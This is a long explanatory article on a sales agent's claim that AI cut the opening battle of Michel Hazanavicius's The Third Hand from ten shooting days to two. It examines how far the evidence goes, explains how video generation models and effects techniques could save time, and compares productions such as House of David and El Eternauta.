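# The use of AI in Michel Hazanavicius's film The Third Hand

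## The film and the statement that AI was used

Michel Hazanavicius is a French film director whose silent film *The Artist* won five Oscars in 2012, including Best Picture and Best Director. His films since then include the war drama *The Search* (2014), the comedy *Final Cut* (2022) and the animated *The Most Precious of Cargoes* (2024).

*The Third Hand* (*La Troisième Main* in French), Michel Hazanavicius's tenth feature, is a silent fantasy in colour set during the First World War and due for release in 2027. It became part of the debate over AI in cinema in September 2026, when Vincent Maraval, whose company Goodfellas sells the film's rights, told an interviewer that the opening battle takes ten days to shoot without AI and two days with it. The press has added a good deal to this short claim, but neither Hazanavicius nor the film's producers have described what the AI did.

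### The film

The film is based on Arthur Dreyfus's novel of the same name. Hazanavicius wrote the screenplay with Thomas Cailley, the director of *The Animal Kingdom* (2023), another French fantasy drama.

Hazanavicius described the plot at a French industry event in late September 2025, and AlloCiné later printed his account in *Un peu à la manière de Dr Jekyll et Mr Hyde* (2026). A soldier wounded at Verdun wakes in the laboratory of a mad German scientist, who has grafted a third hand onto the soldier's abdomen. The hand is extremely violent, and although it sometimes saves his life, it also makes him an outcast. Hazanavicius called the story an allegory of the violence that people who have been to war must go on living with, and of how a person can carry an enemy inside. He described the script as a tragedy disguised as a fantasy film, a little in the manner of Jekyll and Hyde.

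The synopsis that AlloCiné printed beside these remarks tells a slightly different story. In it, shells injure a boy of 14 in the region of Besançon, a city in eastern France well behind the front, and the hand grows out of his navel while he is in the scientist's cellar. Cineuropa's *Michel Hazanavicius' The Third Hand receives an advance on earnings* (2026), published in March, also describes a boy of 14. By September journalists were writing about a young French soldier and a German hand. Perhaps the older synopsis follows the novel and the script made the hero an adult, which would suit the casting of François Civil, an actor in his thirties, but nobody has confirmed this. The discrepancy affects the AI claim because a bombardment that catches one boy in the countryside is much simpler to film than an attack at Verdun, and any estimate of the days needed depends on which of them the script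 contains.

Civil leads the cast with Bérénice Bejo, Rebecca Marder and Michel Fau, according to Cineuropa's *Michel Hazanavicius' The Third Hand now in post-production* (2026). Bejo, Hazanavicius's partner and a star of *The Artist*, is working with him for the eighth time.

Filming began on 8 June 2026 with a budget of €14.2 million, according to *Les Compagnons du cinéma / Studiocanal* (Roche, 2026), a report for the French trade publication Satellifacts. That is a large budget for Hazanavicius, who made *Final Cut* for €4 million. Some of the money is public. The CNC, France's national film agency, granted the project an advance on receipts, which the producer repays from the film's earnings. *Pictanovo*, published by Le Film français in July, also listed Hazanavicius among the recipients of production aid from a regional fund. The fund's committee met on 2 July, when *The Third Hand*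 was in its fourth week of filming, so the aid was presumably for this film.

The shoot was over by early September, as Le Film français reported in *Fin de tournage pour le nouveau long métrage de Michel Hazanavicius*. Those dates allow for at most thirteen calendar weeks, but nobody has published the number of shooting days. A shooting day is one day of filming with cast and crew, and producers use shooting days to plan a film's schedule and work out much of its cost. In the Festival de Cannes' press kit for *Final Cut*, Hazanavicius said that "time is expensive" because a set is full of people at work, all of whom cost money.

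His account of that film also shows that the number of shooting days is only a rough measure of the total work. *Final Cut* opens with a continuous shot of 32 minutes. Hazanavicius and the actors rehearsed it for five weeks, and the stunt, make-up and effects crews joined them for a final week of preparation. The shot then took four days to film, and the successful take came on the last afternoon. Counting only shooting days would leave out all the rehearsal. It would also leave out post-production, when editors, sound crews and effects artists complete a film. *The Third Hand* was at that stage when Maraval made his remark, and Cineuropa reported it in post-production on 23 September.

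### Who produces the film and who sells it

Some of the coverage calls Maraval a producer. On *The Third Hand*, going by everything published so far, he is the seller.

Les Compagnons du Cinéma produces the film. AlloCiné names Studiocanal as co-producer and as the distributor that will release it in French cinemas. The credits in the Festival de Cannes' *La plus précieuse des marchandises (The Most Precious of Cargoes)* also list both companies for Hazanavicius's previous film. Goodfellas is the sales company, which means that it sells the film's rights to distributors in different countries. Such sales often begin before a film is finished.

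Goodfellas seems to have joined the film late. In March 2026 Cineuropa named StudioCanal for both international sales and French distribution, but six months later it named Goodfellas as the seller. No report explains or dates the change, so it is unclear whether Goodfellas, Maraval's company, had any connection with the film when the producers drew up the shooting schedule.

Calling Maraval a "producer" may be a mistake, but it is an understandable one. FRED Film Radio's *Human consent has to be front and centre* describes Goodfellas, formerly Wild Bunch, as a company that both sells and produces films. Maraval also played a producer's role in Hazanavicius's earlier film *Final Cut*. It grew out of a conversation during the first Covid lockdown, when Hazanavicius told Maraval about a comedy he was working on about a film shoot. Maraval's company had just acquired the remake rights to *One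 Cut of the Dead*, a Japanese student film on the same subject. Hazanavicius called him "the producer Vincent Maraval" in the Festival de Cannes interview *Coupez ! (Final Cut), Michel Hazanavicius' tribute to the slaves of film shoots*, and in the press kit he thanked Maraval and two colleagues for making the film possible. Wild Bunch International handled the worldwide sales.

No report lists Goodfellas as a producer of *The Third Hand*, but it may turn out to have a producing credit, because sales companies sometimes invest in the films they sell. Its role matters because a producer has the film's schedule and can compare one version with another, while a seller would more likely have heard the figures from the producers or the director. Maraval has not explained how he got his figures.

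### What Maraval said

He made the remark at the fifth Creative Investors' Conference, a film-finance meeting held on 22 and 23 September 2026 as part of the San Sebastián film festival in northern Spain. The conference was meant to introduce people who make and sell films to people who might invest in them. The festival organised it with CAA Media Finance, the film-finance arm of an American talent agency, and listed Maraval, representing Goodfellas, among 38 executives and experts. The topics included how new technology is reshaping the industry. Screen Daily reported that the festival and the Cannes film market were also bringing a delegation of private investors for the first time.

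Two articles quote Maraval. World of Reel's *Michel Hazanavicius Used AI to Shoot His WWI-Set 'The Third Hand'* (2026) appeared on 22 September, the first day of the conference. AV Club's *The Artist director used AI in new film, says producer* (2026) followed a day later and credited the interview to Variety, the American trade paper. The central quotation is identical in both. Maraval said that the film "starts on the battlefield in the First World War", then added, "Without AI, it's ten days of shooting. With it, it's two days."

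The interviewer pressed Maraval about the people who would have worked on the other eight days. "It's the director's choice," he replied. Neither article reports him confirming or denying that anyone lost work. Jordan Ruimy of World of Reel wrote that Maraval "didn't flinch", while Dennis Perkins of AV Club thought he had pushed the responsibility onto a director who was not there to reply. The answer allows either reading, because directors usually decide how to stage a battle, but pointing this out is also convenient for a seller who is asked about jobs.

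Maraval argued, in World of Reel's paraphrase, that AI lets film-makers tell stories they could not otherwise afford to film. He said the technology will help "if we use AI to open our creativity and imagination". He added that it could make films "more profitable", which AV Club took to mean profitable for investors. AV Club also reports the argument that, in the current film finance market, film-makers more or less have to look to new technology for help, especially on a film with so much period scenery and fighting.

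Maraval went further than many executives had at the previous year's conference. Screen Daily (2025) reported that many there said they used AI to "create efficiencies" and kept it well away from the creative side of the business. The opening battle of a war film belongs to that creative side, and Maraval presented saving time and widening the director's imagination as a single benefit.

### How much weight the statement can bear

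World of Reel and AV Club both took the claim from the same interview, so their agreement confirms the wording but is not further evidence for the figures. AV Club acknowledged that there was only Maraval's word on the subject and that Hazanavicius had not attended.

Maraval also has a financial interest in the claim. His company makes its money by selling films to distributors, and a film that offers a big battle at a modest price is easier to sell. An audience of investors would be glad to hear that one of the most expensive parts of film-making had shrunk by four fifths. But the statement also carried some risk, because AI is unpopular with many film-makers and critics. Within hours, World of Reel was wondering whether the news would hurt the film's chances at Cannes. It therefore seems unlikely that Maraval made up the use of AI altogether. The risk is much weaker evidence for his numbers,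 because ten and two are round figures of the kind people use in conversation, and he could have exaggerated the contrast without any extra risk.

Maraval also spoke in the present tense when he compared two ways of filming a battle. Neither article quotes him as saying that the crew of *The Third Hand* had filmed for two days in June or July, or that an earlier schedule had set aside ten. He very probably meant that the crew had needed two days, since filming had finished some weeks before and people often use the present tense loosely in speech. But "it's two days" could also describe a plan, or a rule of thumb for scenes of this type.

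The figure of two days is much easier to check than the figure of ten. Film crews keep daily records of what they shoot, so anyone with access to the production's paperwork could count the days on the battlefield. The ten days are an estimate for a shoot that never took place, and they depend on what alternative the estimator had in mind. It could have been a battle staged in full for the camera, with trenches, explosions and hundreds of extras, or a smaller staging that an effects company would enlarge by ordinary digital means. Visual effects, meaning images that artists make or alter after filming, with or without AI, were a normal part of war films long before the current software existed. If Maraval was comparing the AI version with a battle done entirely on location, older effects methods might also have saved several of the eight days, and AI would account only for the rest.

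Maraval's own defence of the technology raises another problem with the ten days. He argued that AI lets directors tell stories they could not otherwise afford. If that was true of *The Third Hand*, nobody would have paid for ten days on the battlefield, and without AI Hazanavicius would have filmed a smaller battle or opened the film some other way. Eight days is a real saving only if the production could and would have paid for all ten. Maraval may have meant that AI made the scene both somewhat cheaper and somewhat grander, but his figures describe only the saving.

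Much of the current dispute in the film industry concerns generative AI, software trained on existing material that produces new images, video, sound or text. Film-makers also use AI for tasks that create no new material, such as separating an actor from the background of a shot. Neither article quotes Maraval as saying which kind he meant. He named no program or effects company, and he did not say how many shots in the battle involve AI or what the crew filmed during the two days. His statement is consistent with a few artificial explosions behind real actors, which would be fairly ordinary effects work. It is also consistent with whole shots generated by software, with soldiers who never existed, which would put *The Third Hand* in a much more contested group of films.

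The San Sebastian Festival also announced Ryan Kavanaugh, of a firm called Acme AI and VFX, for the conference. Nothing in the coverage connects the firm with *The Third Hand*, and its presence at the same event is not evidence that it worked on the battle.

Maraval counted only days of shooting. The film was in post-production when he spoke, so people were probably still working on the battle, and some of the effort saved on set may have moved to that stage. He also did not say how long the remaining work would take or what it would cost.

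### Where the coverage went further

Both articles quote Maraval accurately, as far as a comparison of the two can show, but their headlines and summaries go further than he did. World of Reel's headline says Hazanavicius used AI "to shoot" *The Third Hand*. A hurried reader would take this to mean the whole film, but Maraval was talking about the opening. The article also says AI had "a significant role in getting it made", though nothing in his quoted remarks suggests that the production depended on it. Ruimy later writes that the film "openly replaced eight days of battlefield shooting with AI". The eight days were an estimate, but this wording implies that the producers cut eight days from an actual schedule. "Openly" is also generous, since only the film's seller had spoken about it in public.

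AV Club was more careful on the main point, limiting the AI to "one major sequence" below its headline. It was less careful in calling Maraval a producer and in reporting that AI had cut "production" on the sequence from ten days to two. Production can include planning, set building and effects work, which Maraval's figures leave out. The article also treats the loss of jobs and pay as a necessary result of the shorter shoot. That may prove right, but Maraval never endorsed the idea, which was the premise of the question put to him.

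AV Club drew the largest conclusion about Hazanavicius himself, placing him among directors such as Paul Schrader, Steven Soderbergh and Darren Aronofsky who have recently taken up AI, though it noted that this rested on Maraval's word. Using AI on one scene is weak evidence of his position in the public argument about it, and he has not announced one. As of early December 2026, no comment on the claim has come to light from Hazanavicius, Les Compagnons du Cinéma, Studiocanal or any effects supplier. Their silence should not count for much either way, because film-makers often say little about a film's effects while it is unfinished, and correcting a seller's remark would only have drawn more attention to it.

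Hazanavicius's comments on effects date from 2022 and concern a different sort of film. He was proud that *Final Cut* contained nothing digital. The crew did everything on set, using gallons of fake blood, and looked for the cheapest solution each time. But *Final Cut* was a tribute to film-makers who work with no money, and he chose methods to match, so the film is weak evidence that he generally prefers effects made by hand or that the AI battle is a surprising departure. His interest in cheap solutions would carry over more easily than his handmade effects to a First World War battle on a budget of €14.2 million.

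## How AI can reduce the days needed to film a battle

Ten days is an ordinary amount of time to film a large First World War battle. Edward Berger, who directed the German *All Quiet on the Western Front* (2022), told Screen Daily that its tank battle probably took two weeks of a 52-day shoot, because "you can only shoot 40 seconds a day". At that pace, ten days yield just under seven minutes of film. To finish the same battle in the two days that Maraval mentioned, a crew would have to film five times as fast or leave much of the battle unfilmed. AI can help with both, though it removes some causes of delay much more easily than others.

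### Why a trench battle takes so long

A battlefield takes months to prepare. Berger's production designer, Christian Goldbeck, spent nearly two months planning where the trenches should run, according to Netflix Tudum's *‘Making All Quiet on the Western Front’ Takes You into the Trenches* (2023). The production then dug 250 metres of them at an airfield near Prague, on a site the size of three football pitches. The costume department made between 800 and 900 costumes for the extras alone. The hero had 20 uniforms in different states of damage, to match the bullet holes, blood and mud needed in each scene. The actors trained to run, fall and shoot while carrying 15 kilos of kit. Films made of long continuous takes need even more preparation. The team behind *1917* (2019) rehearsed with the main actors for weeks before the designer built sets to match their movements, according to AFC's *The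 Theatre of Operations*.

All this is expensive, but little of it happens during the shooting days that Maraval counted. A production that digs 200 metres less trench may save a lot of money without shortening the shoot. The number of shooting days falls only when filming goes faster or there is less to film.

Berger's crew worked mostly with one camera and up to 400 extras, as Dillon reported in *Back to the Battlefield for All Quiet on the Western Front*. A crew with one camera films an attack in a wide shot, then repeats it for each closer position. Before every take, the extras return to their starting places, the effects crew lays fresh charges, and someone checks that the dirt on each actor matches the previous shot. The cinematographer, James Friend, wanted the smoke lit from behind because it looks best that way, so he planned the shooting directions around the sun's path, and the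 crew often waited for cloud. Heavy equipment such as a 50-foot crane could get stuck in the mud. Some shots ran for two or three minutes and included tanks and exploding bombs, so a mistake near the end could waste the whole take.

Some shots also needed their own sets. An ordinary trench would have collapsed under a tank, so the crew built a separate section with fortified walls for the view from underneath. Berger and Friend had drawn every frame of the battles in advance, and without those drawings filming would presumably have taken longer than two weeks. But the crew also had to coordinate stunt performers and 300 extras under strict Covid rules, according to the Czech Film Commission, so the same battle might be somewhat faster to film today.

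Acting took time, as did explosions and mud. In another scene the hero stabs a French soldier in a shell crater and then watches him die. Berger had scheduled a day and a half for it. The scene ran for 11 minutes in rehearsal, and he decided to keep it at that length, spend four days on it and cut other material to make room for them. Software that adds smoke or soldiers would not have saved the extra days, because they were spent on acting.

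French productions were still working in much the same way in 2026. According to the press kit for SND's war satire *Le Juste*, director Éric Barbier wanted to film in real trenches but could not flood or damage places of remembrance. His designer dug a network of trenches in an abandoned field, planted burnt trees and soaked the ground for days. The film opened in French cinemas on 23 September, the day after Maraval's remark appeared.

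### What older digital effects already did

Albert Dupontel's *See You Up There* (2017) is a closer comparison for *The Third Hand* because it is a French film that opens with a First World War battle. Its designer, Pierre Queffelean, told ADC, the French production designers' association, that his team dug trenches and shell holes in a beet field and planted more than 200 charred tree trunks. The site covered about 2,000 square metres, less than a tenth of the ground Berger had. The effects company Mikros Image retouched all the backgrounds to make the battlefield look larger.

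Visual effects supervisor Cédric Fayolle told The Art of VFX that the explosions around the actors were real. His team repeated them further back, extended no man's land, and added shrapnel bursts in the sky and soldiers in the distance. None of this needed generative AI. Effects artists can combine filmed footage, called a plate, with other picture elements through compositing. Adding scenery that was not there during filming is called set extension.

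The production also saved time by using a second unit, a small separate crew that Fayolle directed. It filmed effects shots while Dupontel worked with the cast, and they found that they could complete more shots in a day. Nobody has published the number of days the battle took. The whole shoot lasted 14 weeks and ended in June 2016, but some of the work of recreating 1919 had moved from the set to computers. About 60 people worked on the effects, which were not ready until April 2017.

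In AlloCiné's *C'est difficile de se passer de cet outil* (2026), Dupontel says that he turned 300 extras into 10,000 for a crowd scene in the political comedy *Second Tour* (2023), and that 1,300 of the film's 2,000 shots contain effects of some kind. The traditional method of crowd multiplication, as this technique is called, is to film the same people several times in different positions and composite the results. Reaching 10,000 this way would have required filming the 300 extras in at least 34 positions, so the artists very probably used digital figures as well. Fayolle's team combined both methods for the Paris street scenes in *See You Up There*.

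These older methods require slow work after filming, because artists must build trees and soldiers as three-dimensional models, reconstruct the camera's movement and match the light. For one railway scene in *See You Up There*, they choreographed 5,000 soldiers and several trains, and spent hours realigning the simulations whenever the edit changed. Generative AI can produce such images directly, which may make them possible on a smaller budget. It also works on shots that the older tools could not handle. Dupontel used it in his latest film to hide cuts between takes in which an actor's position did not match.

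### How a video generation model works

A video generation model is an AI model that makes moving images from text, still pictures or existing footage. Its developers train it on a very large collection of videos. They add random noise to each clip and adjust the model until it can recover the clean clip from the noisy one.

One second of raw video at 24 frames per second and a resolution of 1,280 by 720 contains about 22 million pixels, so a program called an encoder compresses each clip into a much smaller grid of numbers, known as a latent. *PAIWorld* (2026), which describes a video model for robots, uses the encoder from Wan2.1, an open video model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. This encoder compresses video both within each frame and over time.

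*ShotStream* (2026), a system for generating stories shot by shot, also builds on Wan2.1 and gives the equation for adding noise:

$$x_t = (1 - t)x + tz$$

Here $x$ is the compressed clip, and $z$ is a grid of the same size filled with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The number $t$ runs from 0 to 1 and sets the amount of noise in the mixture $x_t$, which is the clean clip when $t$ is 0 and pure noise when $t$ is 1. If one number in the clip is 0.8 and the noise at that position is −0.4, then at $t$ = 0.25 the mixture is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5.

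During training, the model receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and a text description converted to numbers. From these it estimates $z - x$, the direction in which the mixture changes as the noise increases. In the example, the correct value is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. The training software squares the difference between the estimate and the correct value, averages the result over many clips and noise levels, and adjusts the model to reduce that average. A good estimate can be used to remove the noise. In the example, 0.5 − 0.25 × (−1.2) gives the original 0.8.

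To generate a clip, the software starts with random numbers and sets $t$ to 1. The model estimates the direction, the software takes a small step the opposite way and lowers $t$, and the process repeats. It needs several steps because pure noise is compatible with many clips, so the first estimate is a vague average of them. Each step narrows the possibilities, so later estimates are sharper. When $t$ reaches 0, a decoder turns the latent into video frames.

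The text guides every step, so the noise turns into a trench rather than a beach. Still pictures and footage can guide it in a similar way. To alter an existing shot, the software can start with the plate and add only some noise, with $t$ at perhaps 0.6. This keeps the original layout but changes much of the detail.

This procedure does not separately represent the trench as a solid place or a soldier as a person with two hands. Anything the model has learned about them is only implicit in its estimates, which causes many of its errors.

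Seedance 2.0, a video model released by the Chinese company ByteDance in February 2026, gives an idea of what a production could buy shortly before *The Third Hand* began filming. According to *Seedance 2.0* (2026), the model accepts text combined with up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips. It produces clips of 4 to 15 seconds with sound, at 480p or 720p, and can also edit or continue existing footage. In April it ranked first on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' outputs. The tools available for the film's post-production are probably better.

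### Set extension

For a set extension, the crew might dig 20 metres of trench and film the actors in it. The footage then goes into the software with a description and reference pictures of the wider landscape. The model generates the missing ground, sky and distant explosions, and a compositor places these behind the actors so that the front appears to stretch to the horizon.

AI mainly saves preparation time. It also saves some shooting time, because the crew can point the camera in almost any direction without moving to another site and doesn't have to reset distant explosive charges between takes. It might save a whole day if the script would otherwise need a second location. However, the crew still has to film the actors from every angle, and older methods offer many of the same advantages.

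The main difficulty is continuity between shots. A ruined church on the left of the trench must appear on the right when the camera faces the other way, and it must be the same church. *PAIWorld* found that models do this badly if developers simply feed them several camera views as one long sequence. The model then has to learn which parts of the views correspond, and it does not learn this well enough to keep the space consistent. Artists can solve the problem by building a rough three-dimensional model of the battlefield as a guide, but this repeats part of the old work.

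Camera movement makes it harder, because the near ground must move past faster than the far ground throughout the shot. Length is also a problem. In TheWrap's *How the ‘All Quiet on the Western Front’ Crafts Teams Helped Make*, a member of the film's effects team explained that some of its tracking shots last 45 seconds. With a limit of 15 seconds per clip, an artist would need to join at least three generated backgrounds invisibly for such a shot.

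### Crowd multiplication

The crew films perhaps 30 extras in correct uniform running across a field. The AI model uses this footage, along with photographs of the uniforms and equipment, to add more soldiers in the gaps and the background. The finished shot shows an attack by several hundred soldiers.

This can save more shooting time than a set extension. Thirty people get through costume and make-up much sooner than 300, return to their places in a minute or two, and are easier to keep safe near explosives. It saves even more time when the production would otherwise have to film the same extras repeatedly in different parts of the field, because it then needs only one pass.

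Faces and hands are the weak points. Viewers will notice that a soldier's fingers have merged with his rifle if he is near the camera, but not if he is far away behind smoke. *Seedance 2.0* says that consistency among several subjects still needs work, and also lists small deformations and implausible movement in unusual situations. An infantry attack raises all of these problems at once, with dozens of similar men falling, climbing and stumbling into each other. A German detail can also appear on a French uniform halfway through a shot.

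Revisions are also awkward because each generation starts from random noise, so an editor who changes a shot's description or lengthens it by even a second may get different soldiers. The practical solution is to put real extras in the foreground and generated ones well behind them, much as Fayolle did with his digital soldiers.

### Actors filmed on a plain stage

A more radical approach is to film the actors in a studio instead of on a battlefield, perhaps on a strip of mud in front of a plain background. Software separates them from the background, and a video generation model produces the trench, smoke and explosions around them. The model may also change the light on their faces to match.

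Film-makers have long done something similar. Dupontel shot the Moroccan ending of *See You Up There* in the studio car park, as he says in the press kit from Pathé Films (2017). Berger filmed his train scenes between two LED walls, large screens that display the scenery during the take. AI makes the method easier to use for battles, where cutting out the figures is especially laborious. Artists on *All Quiet on the Western Front* had to rotoscope (trace the outlines of) people who were nearly always blurred, which one of them called a very big problem.

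Filming in a studio could save several days. The crew does not have to wait for clouds, free a crane from deep mud or reload explosives between takes. Turning the lights and the actor around also takes less time than moving a crew across a field. But the actors still need just as long to get the performance right, so a scene like the one in Berger's crater would probably still have taken days.

Physical contact is the main weakness. A soldier who throws himself against a trench wall should bring down some earth, and a blast should hit his clothes and make him flinch at the right moment. If the wall and the blast are added months later, the actor can only imagine them. Fayolle thought that the battle in *See You Up There* felt real because the actors "were really in the middle of the explosions". A production can build every object that an actor touches, but each one reduces the time saved.

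Physical contact is easier to show if two people actually perform it. Inquisitr's *Arthur Harari explains deepfake use in Léa Seydoux scene* (2026) describes how Harari's team used a deepfake tool for a scene in *The Unknown* in which Léa Seydoux kisses herself. A second performer probably stood in for the kiss, in which case the software only had to change a face. A war film could treat hand-to-hand combat the same way, with stunt performers fighting and the actors' faces added later. The movement would be convincing because real people performed it, but the crew would still have to rehearse and film the fight.

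### Shots with no filming

The last possibility is to generate a finished shot, several seconds long, from text and reference material, which eliminates the time needed to film it. The director might supply a drawing of the composition, photographs of the actor in uniform and a clip showing the camera movement. This method works best for distant views, such as a shell burst, a flight over the trenches or a line of men in fog.

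ByteDance's tests suggest that such clips are now often good enough to use. Evaluators scored them from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or more as usable. For movement, 98 per cent of Seedance 2.0's clips scored at least 3, compared with 47 per cent for its predecessor. For following instructions, 85 per cent scored at least 3, but only 51 per cent scored 4 or more. Some of the evaluators came from advertising and games, which people mostly view on screens smaller than a cinema's.

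A generated shot must look good and also fit the ones before and after it, with the same face, the same tear in the sleeve and the same direction of attack. If the camera crosses the line between the two armies, the French will seem to be charging their own trenches. In Seitz's *AI Creators Want You to Know AI Filmmaking Is Still 'F--king Hard'* (2026), the American film-maker David Bianchi says his team of four needed 1,200 renders and more than 200 hours to make a generated film of three minutes and 38 seconds. If the shots averaged five seconds, each took between 25 and 30 attempts, compared with the two or three that the test scores alone would suggest. Some of the renders may have been tests or still pictures, though.

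Resolution is another limit. A 720p frame has fewer than half the pixels of a 2K cinema frame and about a tenth of those in a 4K one. Some of Seedance's competitors produce 1080p, and other software can enlarge a clip, but the texture it adds is made up. Voters on Arena preferred Seedance's 720p clips to sharper ones from Google, so movement may matter more than detail on an ordinary screen. But a soft or noisy picture is easier to spot in a cinema, between shots from a professional camera.

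### An invented battle of 40 shots

The following schedule is invented and uses no information about *The Third Hand*. Its battle has 40 shots averaging ten seconds each, for a total of 400 seconds of film, which would take ten days at Berger's pace.

| Route | Shots | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Set extension | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Crowd multiplication | 8 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Actors on a plain stage | 14 | 3 | 1 |
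| Shots with no filming | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 10 | 2 |

On the first day, the crew films in a short trench with 30 extras. In the morning it films the shots whose scenery the software will extend, and in the afternoon it films the attack. On the second day, the crew films the leading actor in a studio as he runs, crouches and falls on a strip of mud. The effects team generates the remaining ten shots, which include aerial views and explosions with no recognisable people.

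The fully generated shots account for only two of the eight days saved. The other six come from filming the remaining 30 shots at 15 a day instead of the four a day in the original schedule. That pace is demanding and would depend on quick resets and very thorough planning. A director who wanted many takes of each shot would need a third or fourth day.

The number of days saved in this example also depends on what AI is compared with. An effects company could have created the set extensions and the crowd by older methods, perhaps with the same small trench and 30 extras. Those 16 shots would then have taken one day instead of five, and the schedule without AI would have been six days. AI would have saved four days compared with that schedule, and fewer if the production had been willing to film the actors in front of a traditional green screen.

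Filming could also easily take longer than two days. If five of the studio shots turn out to need real contact with earth, water or another soldier, they would take about a day on the battlefield at the original pace, and the total would rise to nearly three days. The work after filming could also grow. At Bianchi's rate, the ten generated shots would take about 550 renders, and someone would have to look at all of them.

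### The unknown route and the missing dialogue

Nobody has said which of these methods Hazanavicius used, or whether he combined several. If Maraval's two days were actual shooting days, the crew filmed at least part of the battle, so it probably doesn't consist entirely of generated shots. Maraval's figures are consistent with any of the other methods and many combinations of them.

The battle in *The Third Hand* may have been somewhat easier to make with AI because the film is silent. ByteDance acknowledges that lip movements can fail to match the words in scenes with several speakers, a fault that doesn't arise without spoken dialogue. This is an inference from the type of film, as nobody involved in the production has made the connection.

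The absence of dialogue could also speed up filming, with or without AI. The sound team on *All Quiet on the Western Front* prepared for many weeks, according to Post Magazine's *Filmmaking*. It hid two radio microphones on each main soldier and made 200 pairs of rubber soles because the metal army boots were noisy. A crew that records no dialogue can skip much of this work. The director can shout instructions during a take, and a noisy fan or generator does not spoil it. But these advantages would have shortened the ten-day version too, so they explain little of the difference between ten days and two.

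Silence could even make the close shots harder to generate with AI. Without speech, the audience has to watch faces, gestures and bodies closely to follow the story, and these are where generative AI's mistakes are still most noticeable. Hazanavicius would therefore have had good reason to film his actors' performances and use AI for the distant soldiers, smoke and scenery.

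## What other productions report about AI and time saved

No production appears to have published shooting schedules for the same battle with and without AI. But several film-makers have said how long their AI work took or what it cost, and some of their projects are similar enough to *The Third Hand* to test Maraval's five-to-one ratio. The best match is the work of Jon Erwin, an American director who has used AI for battles and crowds in two biblical series for Amazon.

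### *House of David* and a one-week *Moses*

Erwin used AI in 73 of the 850 effects shots in the first season of *House of David* (2025), his series about the life of the biblical king, according to UBC Allard School of Law's *Amazon Prime Video uses AI to bring epic scenes to life*. The best-known example is a sequence about Goliath's origins. Actors performed in front of green screens, and AI supplied a dark sky, rain, mountains and winged angels, according to the Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs* (May 2026).

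*House of David Speeds Up VFX and Creates Photoreal Scenes*, a case study that promotes the AI company Runway ML, says the sequence took a couple of weeks instead of four to five months. It puts the saving at about five months, which is more than the difference between those figures. The saving was in post-production, so it doesn't show that Erwin's crew spent fewer days on set.

The second season is closer to a war film. Its first episode is more or less one long battle, according to Christianity Today (2025). The season contains 350 to 400 AI-generated images, according to TheWrap's *‘House of David’ Showrunner Defends Using 5x More AI*. Erwin said he could not afford to stage some of the battles and locations physically. He compared the real actor and camera to a hand inside a puppet, and the digital world around them to the puppet. AI generated battle scenes and enlarged the background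 crowds to thousands of people. The crew filmed partly in Greece and partly in front of an LED wall in Los Angeles.

Jeff Thomas, who directed two of the episodes, said that each episode cost less than $5 million, while studios had expected $12 million to $15 million, which would be a saving of at least 58 per cent. Erwin declined to disclose the budget. The comparison has the same weakness as Maraval's, because Erwin was unlikely to get $12 million an episode. When he first pitched the series, he was told to come up with a smaller idea. The second season is good evidence that AI can put a large battle on screen for a modest sum. But Thomas's figures do not separate filming from effects work, and nobody seems to have said how many shooting days the battle took.

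*The Old Stories: Moses* (2026), a three-episode prequel starring Ben Kingsley, offers a better comparison of shooting time. Erwin filmed it in one week in a Los Angeles studio with a crew of 100. The Miami Herald reported that such a production would traditionally have taken months to film, in several locations. A conventional shoot lasting two months, with five-day weeks, would take about 43 shooting days. Erwin's shoot would have been between six and nine times as fast as that, depending on whether his crew worked seven days that week or five.

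Erwin combined several of the methods that could shorten the filming of a trench battle. The set had room for only 20 extras, so his team used AI to add hundreds more. They built palace columns out of cardboard boxes and used AI to cover them with carvings. For the parting of the Red Sea, they generated the water in under an hour, tried 18 versions and showed a tidal wave on a 360-degree LED wall while Kingsley was acting. The wall gave him something to react to, which actors on a plain stage usually lack.

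Some of this speed is visible from outside the production. Erwin thought of the series at Christmas and wrote it in January, and Amazon released it on 14 May. The whole production therefore took less than five months, so Erwin cannot have saved time on set only to spend a year on effects afterwards.

It is less clear how much of the time saved was due to AI. Erwin compared the method to that of *The Mandalorian*, a *Star Wars* series that used LED walls in 2019 with backgrounds made by digital artists. Filming entirely in a studio saves time on travel and waiting for the weather, whether or not AI makes the backgrounds. AI mainly allowed the team to create scenery in three or four days instead of ten weeks, and to change it during the shoot. Kingsley also had only a short gap before his next job, so a slower shoot may not have been possible.

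When the newspaper asked Erwin about the extras whom AI had displaced, he replied that *Moses* "would have never been made otherwise". He estimates that film-makers in general can work "three to five times faster" with these tools. Maraval's ratio is at the top of that range. Erwin has a commercial interest in the estimate, because in April he launched an Amazon-backed company that rents out studios equipped for this kind of filming.

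### The collapsing building in *El Eternauta*

The most widely quoted figure for time saved comes from *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science-fiction series that Netflix released on 30 April 2025. Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, told investors about it on an earnings call on 17 July, according to Shibu's *Netflix Co-CEO Says the Company Used AI on a TV Show* (2025). Netflix's effects team, Eyeline, had worked with the series' makers on a shot of a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. Comics Beat quotes Sarandos from the transcript as saying that the team completed the sequence "10 times faster" than it could have with traditional effects tools.

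This ratio is twice as large as Maraval's, but it measures something different, because Sarandos was comparing one kind of effects work with another. The production would not have demolished a real block in Buenos Aires, so the sequence needed visual effects with or without AI. If the older method would have taken 20 weeks, for example, the new one took two, but the number of shooting days might have been the same.

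In the remarks that the press quoted, he did not say how many weeks or hours either version took. He also said that the sequence would have been too expensive to make without AI, according to The Decoder's *Netflix used generative AI to create a VFX scene*. That is believable for a series with a budget of $15 million, as reported by Film Stories, but it means that the slower version was never made and its time was an estimate. The team also used virtual production tools, a category that includes LED walls, and some of the speed may have come from those.

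Maraval left open whether any time AI saved in filming a battle was offset by extra work afterwards. Sarandos's figure for *El Eternauta* suggests that AI can speed up the effects work too, at least on a sequence with a lot of falling masonry and no close-ups of actors. Creating distant shell bursts for a war film is a fairly similar task.

### Doug Liman's 20 days in a grey room

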